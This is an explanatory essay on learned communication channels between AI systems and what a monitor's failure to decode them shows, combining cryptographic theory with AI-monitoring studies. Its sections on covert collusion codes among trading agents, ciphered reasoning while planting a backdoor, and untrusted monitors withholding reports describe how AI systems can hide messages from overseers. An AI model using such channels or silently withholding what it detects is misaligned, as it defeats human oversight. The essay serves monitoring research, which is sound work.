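# What a monitor's failure to decode learned messages between AI systems shows

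## The question and the parties to it

AI systems trained to work together can develop a *learned communication channel*, a way of passing information to one another that nobody designed. The messages may be invented symbols, ordinary sentences with a second meaning, or lists of numbers. Such a channel makes the systems harder to supervise, because a person or program monitoring it may be unable to decode the messages.

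Cryptographers and AI safety researchers both study readers that fail to decode messages. Cryptographers want the reader to fail because they treat it as an eavesdropper, while safety researchers worry when it fails because they need it to oversee AI systems. Each field can use the other's results, but what a result shows depends on who the reader was and why it failed.

### Sender, receiver, eavesdropper, monitor, overseer

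Cryptographers have given the parties names since the 1970s. Alice sends a message, Bob receives it, and Eve, the eavesdropper, intercepts what passes between them and tries to recover the message. The names stand for roles, which a person or a machine can fill. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016), all three are neural networks.

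Eve is an intruder, but in 1984 Gustavus Simmons introduced a reader with authority over the other two parties. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (2011) retells his scenario, the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, and they can only send messages through Wendy, the warden, who reads them. If she finds a message she can't understand, or one that merely looks suspicious, both prisoners go to a high-security prison. Encryption alone is therefore no use to them. They have to hide that they are communicating secretly at all, which is called steganography.

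Wendy both reads the letters and decides what happens to the prisoners. With AI systems, different parties usually do these two jobs. A *monitor* is any system or person that reads messages in order to flag harmful ones. An *overseer* is the human or AI that must decide, partly from monitors' reports, whether a system is safe. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division between an auditor, who runs the investigation, and a sentinel, a trusted model that is about as capable as the receiver but lacks the code. An overseer who relies on a monitor is limited by what that monitor can read. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) points out that language-model agents can communicate through internal states that never appear in the public transcript, and a monitor that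 has only the transcript will miss this communication.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example using two agents built on Dream-7B, a language model that writes by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. One agent had to report on one of ten slots in a table that only its partner could see, and the partner did not know which slot. The first agent sent a request, and the partner looked up the code in that slot and sent it back. Each message consisted of four vectors of 128 numbers and contained no words. The researchers trained small modules to write and read these vectors, and rewarded messages that preserved the requested slot and the returned code, but they did not decide what the numbers should stand for.

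The receiving agent always answered correctly when it got the proper messages. With no message, it was right in 9.8% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing among ten options. With messages from a different example, it was never right. When the researchers changed an entry in the partner's table, the answer changed to match the new entry in every case. These results showed that the messages carried information about the table, without the researchers having to translate any of the vectors.

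Channels of this kind are a decade old. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) let agents broadcast vectors whose content nobody had specified. In one game, five agents each had to pull a different lever, and the score was the share of levers pulled. They scored 0.59 without messages and 0.94 or 0.99 with them, depending on the training method. In a traffic game, the researchers could interpret some of the vectors. They ran the simulation with only two cars, recorded where the cars were whenever one braked, and found that certain groups of vectors corresponded to certain positions on the road.

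### Training, adversaries, keys and chance

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers choose a *loss*, a formula that turns the network's output into a single number measuring how wrong it was. A program then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes together, and repeats the procedure on more examples. When one network's output vector is another network's input, the same calculation runs back through the vector into the sender. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that this turns the agents into a single large network. The calculation cannot run back through discrete symbols in the same way, so researchers can use reinforcement learning for these, which makes choices more probable when a reward followed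 them. In both cases the code is a by-product of doing the task, and the loss includes no term for legibility to outsiders or for secrecy.

Secrecy becomes part of the training when the engineers add an opponent. The best-known version of training against an adversary pairs a generator, which produces fake samples, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. Each one's success increases the other's loss, and the program updates both at every step. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) says that for networks of sufficient capacity, the end point is fakes that follow the same distribution as the real data and a discriminator that outputs one half for every sample. He adds that the proof of convergence assumes players who can adjust their whole strategy directly. The proof therefore does not cover real networks, which adjust parameters instead. A discriminator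 that always outputs one half may be facing perfect fakes, or it may have trained badly. The same doubt applies to a *co-trained eavesdropper*, a network that learns to attack a code while the code adapts to it.

A *key* is a piece of information that fixes how a coding operation runs. Under a definition in *cryptographic key*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, someone who knows the key can reproduce or reverse the operation, and someone who does not know it cannot. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob one bit, a 0 or a 1, and the two of them have secretly tossed a coin. On heads she sends the bit as it is, and on tails she flips it. Bob knows the toss, so he can undo the flip. Eve, who does not know the toss, sees a 1 and cannot tell whether it is a true 1 or a flipped 0, because both are equally likely. A key can also be informal. Two systems with a history of past exchanges,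 or with the same expectations about how a word is used, have a *shared context* that can serve as a key even though nobody issued one.

Performing at *chance level* means doing no better than someone who never saw the message. Chance is one half for a fair yes-or-no question and one tenth for ten equally likely options. If nine messages in ten are harmless, a monitor that always answers "harmless" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. Scoring far below chance is a sign that information got through. An eavesdropper that gets all 16 bits of a message wrong has recovered the message, since anyone can flip the bits back. One that is guessing gets about eight wrong. The zero score in the Dream-7B experiment is also a sign of information, because the receiver was following a message meant for another example.

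### Detecting, decoding and judging

"The monitor failed" can mean that it did not *detect* that a message had hidden content, did not *decode* that content, or did not correctly *judge* whether the content was harmful. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives examples of several of these failures in a simulated market. The traders were language-model agents, and in some markets two sellers had a private code. If the first seller's message began with S, the second was supposed to hold its price, and if it began with L, the second was supposed to lower it. A separate language model read the first seller's messages and had to say whether the market contained collusion. It answered "no" in all 50 markets.

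In ten of those the sellers shared a bonus, and one seller stated its intention plainly, with remarks such as "Sticking with my ask this hour". The monitor had nothing to decode, so its failure to detect collusion was purely one of judgement. It missed the collusion because a single seller's remark does not look like coordination. When the monitor had every seller's messages, it made the opposite error and flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody colluded, because the sellers there talked openly about price floors.

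In the markets with the letter code, the monitor failed to detect that a code was in use. Anyone who knows the rule can decode the messages at a glance. But the seller's messages came from a script that produced the same mix of remarks and first letters whether or not the code was in force, so the code could not be detected from those messages alone.

When AI systems exchange vectors, a monitor can tell that a message has passed but fails to decode it. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes such messages as opaque and in need of extra tools to interpret. Denamganaï's test also detects messages without decoding them. It rewords each message while keeping the meaning, then compares how much the partner's pricing changes with how much an uninvolved agent's pricing changes when put in the partner's place. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, the gap was 0.59 with the letter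 code alone and near zero in markets without a code. An overseer would learn from this that a private channel exists and who is acting on it, but not what the messages mean. The test cannot detect a code based on the choice of topic, because rewording doesn't change the topic.

### Two inferences from one failure

When an eavesdropper or monitor fails to decode messages between AI systems, people may conclude that other overseers, human or AI, would fail too. They may instead conclude that the systems sent nothing harmful, because the monitor found nothing.

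A monitor's failure to decode messages between AI systems might be taken as evidence that other overseers would fail too, or that the messages are harmless, but the conditions that support one conclusion weaken the other. If the code defeats every reader without the key, other overseers who lack the key would also fail. But the monitor would have found nothing whether the message was a plan for sabotage or a remark about the weather, so its failure to flag anything is no evidence of harmlessness. If a competent reader could break the code, a competent monitor's failure to flag anything is some evidence of harmlessness, because it would probably have flagged a harmful message. But because such a code can be broken, one eavesdropper's failure is a poor guide to how better readers would do.

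Both conclusions are true in one case, when the messages contained nothing hidden and nothing openly harmful. Other readers would also correctly find nothing. But this case can look exactly like the others to the monitor. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor may do no better than chance at telling an honest sender from one that leaks private facts if it cannot match each message with the facts behind it, even when it knows the exact distribution of the honest sender's messages.

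### Four reasons for finding nothing

What a failure is worth as evidence therefore depends on its cause. There are four candidates:

- Nothing was there to find.
- The decoder was too weak, and a larger network, longer training or more computing time would have extracted the content.
- The decoder lacked the key, or the shared context that served as one.
- The monitor read the message and did not report it.

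If an experimenter removes a message or swaps it for another and the receiver behaves differently, something got through. Finding out what requires both operations. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) distinguishes whether a message encodes information, whether the receiver reacts to a message being present, and whether it uses the particular content. In one of the paper's tests, on school mathematics problems, opening the channel changed accuracy by only −1.00 percentage point. But a message from the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them, so the receiver was using the content despite the small net change. A receiver can also do better with a message merely because the message gives it extra computation, which could be mistaken for communication. Tests of this kind miss content that affects behaviour only later,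 as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge.

Trying a stronger decoder can help show whether the first was too weak. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to reason about coin flips in codewords, Sun for heads and Moon for tails, and showed its reasoning to models that had not learned the words. When they made those models think for longer, the models worked out the codewords more often, and the trained model's advantage over them shrank.

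Giving the monitor the key tests directly whether lacking it caused the failure. In the same study, a second model used four codewords, and outside readers were scored from 0, where they gained as much from the text as the coding model, to 1, where they gained nothing. A reader with none of the codewords scored 0.92, one with two scored 0.29, and one with all four scored about zero. The longer-thinking experiment suggests that there is no sharp line between a monitor that is too weak and one that lacks the key. A reader that thinks for long enough can guess a key made of two everyday words, but more thinking doesn't help it work out the secret coin toss.

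A monitor's choice to stay silent is the hardest cause of failure to isolate, because it produces the same score as an inability to decode the message. Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program, and asked other models to recover the secret input that would trigger the backdoor. Readers based on the newer GPT-5 did worse, relative to the coding model, than readers based on GPT-4.1. Perhaps the GPT-4.1 readers shared habits of expression with the coding model, a form of shared context. Or perhaps GPT-5's stricter guardrails kept it from reporting all it understood. An untrusted monitor, an AI that may itself be misaligned, could stay silent on purpose. Testers can insert *planted messages*, hidden messages whose content they know, and count how many a monitor flags. But a miss could still mean either that the monitor couldn't decode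 the message or that it wouldn't report it. Telling these apart takes a second reader of similar ability with no reason to stay silent, or some measure of what the monitor understood that does not rely on its own report.

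## What theory allows one to conclude from a failed decoder

In information theory, a successful decoder proves that the intercepted message carries information about the secret, and its score gives a minimum for how much. If a decoder reports everything it recovers and still does no better than chance, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, which was already known before the test.

### From a score to a lower bound

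Let M be the secret and C the message that Eve intercepts, which may be a string of bits, a sentence or a list of numbers. Before Eve sees anything, each possible secret m has a probability p(m). Once she has intercepted c, the correct probability of m is p(m|c). A decoder is a rule that takes c and assigns its own probability, q(m|c), to every possible m. The argument needs four quantities, all in bits:

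- The *entropy* H(M) is the average of −log₂ p(M). It measures how uncertain the secret is before anyone sees C. A fair yes-or-no secret has an entropy of 1 bit, and a string of 16 fair coin tosses has 16.
- The *conditional entropy* H(M|C) is the average of −log₂ p(M|C). It is the uncertainty that remains for a reader of C who has the correct probabilities and unlimited computing time.
- The *mutual information* I(M;C) is H(M) − H(M|C), the uncertainty that C removes. This is the *leakage*.
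- The *cross-entropy* L(q) is the average of −log₂ q(M|C), a penalty on the decoder. The penalty is 0 if the decoder gave the true secret a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave it one half, and 2 bits if it gave it one quarter.

Testers can measure L(q) by running the decoder on held-out messages, meaning messages that played no part in its training. They cannot measure H(M|C) directly, because they do not know p(m|c). Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, set out a relation between the two that they credit to Barber and Agakov:

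1. For any single message, −log₂ q(m|c) equals −log₂ p(m|c) plus log₂(p(m|c)/q(m|c)).
2. Averaging over all messages turns this into L(q) = H(M|C) + D, where D is the average of the last term.
3. D is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the decoder's probabilities lie from the correct ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.
4. H(M|C) is therefore at most L(q), and so I(M;C) is at least H(M) − L(q).

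A secret that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. If a decoder is right 90% of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of 90%, its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, so C leaks at least 0.53 bits. A decoder that always gives each answer 50% has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, which makes the bound zero. The true leakage is the bound plus D. If C carries no information about the secret, D is zero and no decoder could do better. But D is 1 bit if C gives the secret away completely and this decoder has missed all of it. The cross-entropy is the same in both cases, and the testers can't calculate D because they don't have the correct probabilities.

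The bound can fall below zero even when there is a leak. A decoder that is right 70% of the time but always puts 99.9% on its answer has a cross-entropy of about 3 bits, which gives a bound of about −2. Lowering the stated probability to 70%, without changing any answers, raises the bound to 0.12 bits. Testers also need to know H(M), which they do if they choose the secrets themselves. If they don't know it, they can still compare how much two different signals reveal about the same secret, as Poole and colleagues note.

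### Secrecy against every reader

An upper limit on leakage must hold for every possible decoder, including those nobody has built. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon asked how secure a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He called secrecy *perfect* when intercepting the ciphertext doesn't change the probabilities the enemy assigns to the possible messages, so that p(m|c) = p(m) for every message m and ciphertext c. H(M|C) then equals H(M), and the leakage is zero.

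The *one-time pad* achieves this. Its key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and Alice combines the two with XOR, which gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. The secret coin toss that flips or keeps a single bit is a one-time pad with a one-bit key. If the message is 101 and the key is 011, Alice sends 110. The message 000 with the key 110 would have produced the same string. Each of the eight possible messages has exactly one key that produces 110, and all eight keys are equally likely, so seeing 110 gives Eve no reason to prefer any message.

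Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, contrast this with a cipher in which 800 keys turn "attack at dawn" into the string Eve has intercepted and only 600 turn "attack at dusk" into it. If she thought the two messages equally likely beforehand, she can now guess dawn and be right 57% of the time. They also prove that secrecy is perfect exactly when every yes-or-no test on the ciphertext, including the output of a neural network of any size, is equally likely to come out "yes" for every message.

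Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, Eve could decrypt the ciphertext under every key and rule out any message that never came up. A one-gigabyte video therefore needs a one-gigabyte key, and a cipher that reuses key bits loses the guarantee. Eve can also learn from a message's length. If Alice encrypts "yes" or "no" without padding the shorter word, Eve can tell which one she sent by counting the characters.

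AI systems with a learned code may have no random key, only a code that outsiders have not seen. Shannon's framework covers this case, because a codebreaker who does not know the type of cipher can treat the type as part of the key. But a fixed code is a key reused in every message, so each message gives the codebreaker more evidence about it. Shannon estimated how much text an enemy with unlimited time would need before only one solution remained plausible. For a cipher that swaps each letter of English for another, it is about 30 letters, despite there being about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair the letters. Beyond that length, the message is protected only by the work needed to find the solution.

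That estimate depends on the enemy knowing what ordinary English looks like. Shannon remarked that the prior probabilities for an intercepted message between Martian invaders would be too uncertain to mean anything. Messages in a vector code that agents develop themselves may be closer to the Martian case than to English, although a tester who can see the agents' inputs has a much better idea of what the messages might be about.

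### Secrecy against every feasible reader

Because long keys are impractical, modern cryptography uses a weaker standard of security. A scheme meets it if attackers whose computations would finish in a reasonable time on real computers can gain only an advantage too small to matter.

Boneh and Shoup define this standard with a game. Eve chooses two messages of the same length and gives them to a challenger. The challenger draws a random key, encrypts one message and returns the ciphertext. Eve then answers 0 or 1. Her *advantage* is the difference between how often she answers 1 when the challenger encrypts one message and how often when it encrypts the other. Her advantage is 0 if she ignores the ciphertext and 1 if she can always tell the messages apart. A cipher is *semantically secure* if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. To illustrate "negligible", Boneh and Shoup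 suggest an advantage of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the best attack that 10,000 computers could run in ten years.

Eve's task is easier when she chooses two messages and has to tell which one Alice sent than when she has to recover an unknown message. If she can recover messages, she can also win this game by submitting two random messages, decrypting the answer and checking which one it matches. Winning doesn't mean she can recover messages, because a code might hide most of a message and still reveal which of the two Alice sent. An eavesdropper that can tell messages apart might therefore look like a failure if testers score it on reconstructing whole messages. A monitor that has to separate harmful messages from harmless ones may only need to tell messages apart.

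Perfect secrecy is defined against every reader and semantic security against every efficient reader, but a trained eavesdropper is a single reader. Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that their model of the adversary "avoids quantification" and that its guarantees are much weaker as a result. Training tries many settings of Eve's parameters, but it searches only among networks of one design and may stop well short of the best of them.

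In *Memorization for Good*, Stevens and Su (2023) played a version of the game with trained classifiers. Their cipher adjusts GPT-2, a small public language model, until it reproduces Alice's message. Alice sends the adjustment as a list of 10,000 numbers, which Bob needs the key to apply. The researchers encrypted a news text and a string of random bytes 500 times each. They trained five kinds of classifier on 800 ciphertexts and tested how well they could identify which text each of the other 200 encrypted.

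Four classifiers attacked the same ciphertexts with different results. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a ciphertext by the most similar training examples, scored 50%. Gradient-boosted decision trees scored 70%, and a support vector machine and a small neural network both scored 100%. When the researchers replaced the 10,000 numbers with six summary figures, such as the mean and the standard deviation, the nearest-neighbour classifier also scored 100%. Classifiers that did well on one pair of texts did not always do well on another. When both texts were news, the neural network scored 48% and the support vector machine 78%.

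Stevens and Su then altered the cipher so that all its outputs resembled draws from the same normal distribution. Of 40 further tests, only one beat chance, with a score of 58%. They counted a result as significant if luck would produce it less than 5% of the time, so luck alone could explain about two such successes. The trained classifiers failed almost completely, yet Stevens and Su still describe the cipher as not semantically secure.

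They also point out that popular ciphers such as AES have no proof of hardness and have only resisted the strongest published attacks. Cryptographers therefore do treat failed attacks as evidence. But many specialists who knew the AES algorithm spent years trying different methods on it, and their failures cover far more of the possible attacks than the failure of one trained network does.

### Information that a class of decoders can use

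Testers can also aim for something between one trained decoder and every efficient attacker, by fixing a class of decoders, such as all linear ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call the class V. H_V(M|C) is the lowest cross-entropy that decoders in V can reach when they see C, and H_V(M) is the lowest they can reach without it. The *usable information* is the difference:

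I_V(C→M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M|C)

V must include decoders that ignore C, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains all possible decoders, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Computation can increase usable information but never Shannon information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a public-key encryption method. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both carry the same Shannon information about, for example, an opponent's plans. Ordinary text classifiers can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the text. Anwar and colleagues extend the definition of usable information from cross-entropy to any score the testers care about, such as accuracy. They define a "steganographic gap" as the receiver's usable information minus that of a comparable reader without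 the code.

A two-bit message is enough to show that usable information can differ from Shannon information. Alice has a secret bit M, equally likely to be 0 or 1. She tosses a fair coin to get C₁, sets C₂ to M XOR C₁, and sends both bits as the message C. The secret is then C₁ XOR C₂, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. Each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, but the two together determine it, so H(M|C) is zero and the leakage is one bit.

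A linear decoder given the pair computes a weighted sum w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + b and converts it smoothly into a probability that M is 1. Changing C₁ from 0 to 1 should raise that probability when C₂ is 0 and lower it when C₂ is 1. These cases are equally common, so the best single weight for C₁ is zero, as it is for C₂. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming exercise that fits a linear model to the four cases, gets zero weights and a constant output of 0.5. The decoder therefore gives a probability of 50% for every message, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the usable information is zero.

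A decoder that can multiply the two inputs always recovers the secret. If each 0 is written as +1 and each 1 as −1, the product of the inputs is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, which is the secret in the same notation. The usable information for this decoder is therefore one bit.

The figure depends on exactly which decoders the class allows. If a linear decoder may apply a cut-off to its weighted sum and assign any probability to each side, it can separate 00 from the other three pairs. The secret is certainly 0 after 00, and it is 1 two times in three after the others. *The XOR Problem*, a course chapter, notes that XOR and its opposite are the only two of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits that a linear cut-off cannot reproduce exactly. Even so, a cut-off can match XOR on three of the four pairs.

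| Decoder | Correct answers | Cross-entropy | Usable information | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, converted smoothly | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Weighted sum with a cut-off | 75% | 0.69 bits | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Product of the two inputs | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Alice can spread the secret M over more bits by sending any number of coin tosses and a last bit that makes the XOR of the whole string equal to M. A monitor that misses even one bit of the string has no Shannon information about the secret, because the missing bit acts as the key to a one-time pad. A monitor with the whole string needs no key and only has to find the right computation. Whether a decoder failed because it was too weak or because it lacked a key can therefore depend on whether somebody logged a single bit.

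### What samples can certify

Failure supports an upper bound on usable information if the class of decoders is simple enough. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information from N samples is close to the true value if the class has low *Rademacher complexity*, meaning its decoders are bad at fitting random noise. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Their formula gives an error of less than 0.06 bits from a million samples, with 98% confidence, for linear decoders with small weights and with inputs and outputs of length at most 1.

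The guarantee assumes that the testers have found the best decoder in the class. For linear decoders, a standard calculation can find it. Training a neural network may produce a poor decoder, and then a measured value near zero may mean only that the training went badly. A class of large networks may also fit noise so well that the error term is too big to be useful.

There is no similar guarantee for Shannon leakage. Suppose the intercepted messages are long and no message occurs twice. Then a table that lists each message beside its secret recovers every secret, whatever the secrets were. The table might be part of the real code or it might be meaningless, so the samples alone are consistent with both a complete leak and no leak.

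Certifying a large leak is also difficult if the testers do not know how the secrets are distributed. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers any method that reports a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. It proves that from N samples such a method will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 10,000 samples, the ceiling is about 23 nats, or 34 bits.

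The proof works because a sample from a modest number of possible secrets can look like a sample from an enormous number. If there are five billion equally likely secrets, 10,000 samples will contain no repeats about 99% of the time. They will also usually contain no repeats if there are vastly more secrets. So a method that must not overstate the entropy of the smaller set, which is about 32 bits, cannot report much more than that for the larger set.

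Testers who choose the secrets can avoid this problem because they know H(M). Suppose they plant random 1,000-bit strings, and a decoder recovers all 10,000 held-out strings. If the decoder always assigns a little probability to the other possible strings, the testers can use a standard formula for sampling error, which McAllester and Stratos also use, to certify a leak of about 980 bits.

Knowing H(M) is not enough to put an upper bound on how much information the messages carry about the secrets. That also requires a lower bound on H(M|C), which amounts to a proof that no model, however capable, could predict the secrets from the messages better than the bound allows. McAllester and Stratos compare lower bounds on entropy to proofs that superintelligence does not exist, and are not surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

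Researchers often estimate mutual information with *contrastive* methods, but a low estimate does not always mean a small leak. InfoNCE, the best known of these methods, takes a batch of K secrets with their intercepted messages and trains a network to give true pairs higher scores than mismatched ones. For each true pair, it divides the pair's score by the average score of K pairings, one of which is the true pair itself. All scores are positive, so the average is at least 1/K of the true pair's score, and the ratio cannot exceed K. The estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it cannot exceed log K, however much the messages leak.

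With a batch of 128, the cap is 7 bits, or 4.85 nats. McAllester and Stratos tested the method on artificial data whose true mutual information was 106 nats (about 153 bits), and it gave 4.85 nats. An estimate below the cap isn't an upper bound on the leakage either. Poole and colleagues prove that InfoNCE gives a lower bound, and a weak scoring network will produce a low estimate however large the leak is. On the two-bit XOR message, a network that could only form weighted sums of C₁ and C₂ would give an estimate of zero.

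McAllester and Stratos came much closer on the same data, with 104 nats, by estimating H(M) and H(M|C) separately and subtracting. But their estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. On randomly shuffled pairs of English and German sentences, it was −2.64 bits, although true mutual information is never negative.

### What would justify an upper bound

An upper bound on what can be decoded from the messages requires either a proof that covers every decoder in a class or a limit on the channel itself. The proof for the one-time pad covers all decoders. Proofs of semantic security cover all efficient decoders, usually on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues covers a class of decoders simple enough to search.

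Poole and colleagues describe another way to cover all decoders, by analysing the sender. This requires p(c|m), the probability that the sender produces c when the secret is m. For any fixed set of probabilities r(c), the leakage is at most the average of log₂(p(c|m)/r(c)). In the coin-toss cipher, p(c|m) is one half whatever the secret is, so setting r(c) to one half gives an upper bound of zero without using a decoder. For a neural network that encrypts with a random 16-bit key, testers could find p(c|m) by running the network on all 65,536 keys for each secret, but this would be impossible with a 128-bit key.

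A limit on the channel is cruder, since it only means that an eight-bit message cannot carry more than eight bits about anything. But it applies to Bob as well as to Eve, even if Bob shares a key with the sender. A proof of zero leakage to Eve does not limit what two AI systems have told each other, because a one-time pad leaks nothing to Eve while Bob receives the entire message.

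## Eavesdroppers trained alongside the code they attack

Abadi and Andersen first trained a code and its eavesdropper together in 2016. They gave one network, Alice, random 16-bit messages, each with a new random 16-bit key. Alice turned each message and key into 16 numbers between −1 and 1. A second network, Bob, received the numbers and the key and tried to reconstruct the message. Eve, the eavesdropper, tried to do the same with only the numbers. All three networks started with random parameters, and nobody showed Alice and Bob a cipher. Because the key was as long as the message, they could have learned the one-time pad, but the networks' design didn't force them to.

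### How the training works

Eve's loss is the number of message bits it gets wrong, averaged over random messages and keys. For one message with bits m₁ to m₁₆, it is

L_E = |m₁ − g₁| + |m₂ − g₂| + … + |m₁₆ − g₁₆|

where g₁ to g₁₆ are Eve's guesses. A guess can be a fraction, so answering one half for every bit gives a loss of 8, which is also the average loss from tossing a coin for each bit. Bob's loss, L_B, is the same sum for Bob's guesses.

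Alice and Bob share a loss that should fall when Bob reads better and when Eve reads worse. Abadi and Andersen first define it as L_B − L_E, where L_E belongs to the best possible Eve for the current code. But training only provides an imperfect Eve, and against an imperfect Eve this loss would reward Alice and Bob for making all 16 answers wrong, which reveals the message as surely as 16 right ones. The researchers therefore used a loss that aims for random guessing:

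L_AB = L_B + ((8 − L_E)/8)²

The second term is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong, and it rises to 1 when Eve gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

Squaring keeps the penalty small when Eve gets close to 8 bits wrong. If she gets only 6.2 bits wrong on a single message, that adds about 0.05 to the loss, as much as a 0.05-bit error by Bob would add. Abadi and Andersen wanted a small penalty here because even a guessing Eve is sometimes lucky, and they got no satisfactory results without squaring. They acknowledge that, as a result, the finished codes usually let Eve recover slightly more than she would by guessing.

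Alice and Bob train on one batch of 4,096 messages, then Eve trains on two batches, and the cycle repeats. The extra batch gives Eve an advantage without fitting her too closely to one version of the code. In one successful run, Alice and Bob first developed a code that Eve was also gradually learning to read. Around step 10,000 they began to change the code faster than Eve could adapt, and by about step 15,000 Bob was reading the messages almost perfectly while Eve did little better than random guessing.

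### New attackers against a finished code

A run counted as a failure if Bob's error stayed above 0.05 bits or if Eve's error never rose above 7.3 bits. Six of the 20 runs failed. For the other 14, the researchers stopped training Alice and Bob, then retrained Eve from scratch five times, for up to 250,000 steps each time. The best retrained Eve for each code got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1, so none of the 14 codes would have passed the 7.3-bit threshold that they had passed with their original Eves.

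The retrained Eves had the same design as the originals, so the difference came from the training. They could train for many more steps, and the code they attacked no longer changed. Each original Eve also faced a code that Alice and Bob had adjusted specifically to defeat it. Although the experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered, it does show that a co-trained eavesdropper's failure doesn't mean an identical network trained from scratch would fail, let alone a more capable overseer.

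Abadi and Andersen then set a second, "somewhat arbitrary" standard, under which a code succeeded if the retrained Eves got at least 6 bits wrong. Ten of the 20 runs met it. With batches of 512 messages instead of 4,096, only a third did. The researchers briefly examined one successful code and found it was not simply XOR. Changing one bit of the key strongly changed three to six of the 16 numbers Alice sent. They did not work out the whole cipher, so the retrained Eves' errors were their main evidence of its strength.

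Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which Alice has no secret key. A fourth network computed a public key from Bob's secret key, and all the networks, including Eve, could see it. In most runs Alice and Bob appeared to have learned to communicate secretly, but a retrained Eve then read the messages nearly as well as Bob. One code resisted five retrained Eves, but after Alice and Bob trained further, Eve could read that one too. Abadi and Andersen think the most likely explanation is that the networks had found "security by obscurity", a code that was merely hard to figure out.

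The public-key results are especially relevant to AI systems that share a code but no random key. If Bob can always decrypt, the public key and the ciphertext together determine the message, so all 16 bits leak regardless of Eve's accuracy. An eavesdropper that fails has all the information it needs and lacks only the right computation. The runs that appeared secret show that an Eve trained alongside the code can easily fail to learn that computation.

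In another experiment, the networks had to hide one fact while publishing others. Alice received three correlated numbers, which might represent attributes of a person, and published an estimate of a fourth, which might represent a decision about that person. The estimate was not supposed to reveal the third number. Alice also sent a ciphertext that let Bob improve the estimate. To measure chance level, the researchers trained a "Blind Eve" whose only information was the distribution of the hidden number. Early in training, the real Eve's error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than Blind Eve's, but this advantage later disappeared. However, the researchers tested only an Eve that had trained alongside the code, and did not train a new one to attack the finished code.

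### From wrong bits to leaked bits

When the message bits are random and independent, testers can convert Eve's errors into a minimum leakage using the cross-entropy bound:

1. Suppose Eve gets a particular bit wrong with probability e. A decoder that gives Eve's answer a probability of 1 − e has a cross-entropy of h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) on that bit.
2. The whole message has an entropy of 16 bits, so the leakage is at least 16 minus the sum of the 16 values of h(e).
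3. For a given average number of wrong bits, that sum is largest when Eve finds every bit equally hard. The leakage is therefore at least 16 × (1 − h(L_E/16)).

Fractional guesses don't affect the argument. If Eve's guess is 0.7, a decoder can answer 1 with 70% probability, and its error rate then equals Eve's average loss.

An error of 7.3 bits out of 16 is an error rate of about 45.6%. At that rate h(e) is 0.9945, so each bit leaks at least 0.0055 bits and the whole message leaks at least 0.09 bits. The experiment's other results convert the same way. The last column of the table gives the leakage if Eve's errors are as uneven as possible, so that it reads some bits perfectly and guesses the rest.

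| Eve's error, out of 16 bits | Where it comes from | Leakage if all bits are equally hard | Leakage if Eve reads some bits perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | Threshold during training | 0.09 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 6.97 | Retrained Eve, strongest code | 0.19 bits | 2.1 bits |
| 6.1 | Retrained Eves, mean | 0.66 bits | 3.8 bits |
| 4.67 | Retrained Eve, weakest code | 2.1 bits | 6.7 bits |

The third column shows what testers can prove from the average error alone. They may be able to prove more if they record the error for each bit separately. With an average of 4.67 wrong bits, Eve might be slightly better than chance across the whole message, or might read six or seven bits correctly every time. The difference matters to an overseer if one of those bits encodes whether to carry out a plan.

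A small leak can also grow if Alice repeats a message. Against the weakest code, Eve got about 29% of bits wrong on average. If Alice sent the same message 15 times under 15 different keys, Eve could take the majority of her 15 guesses for each bit. This would cut her error rate to about 4%, assuming her errors were equally common on every bit and independent from one key to the next.

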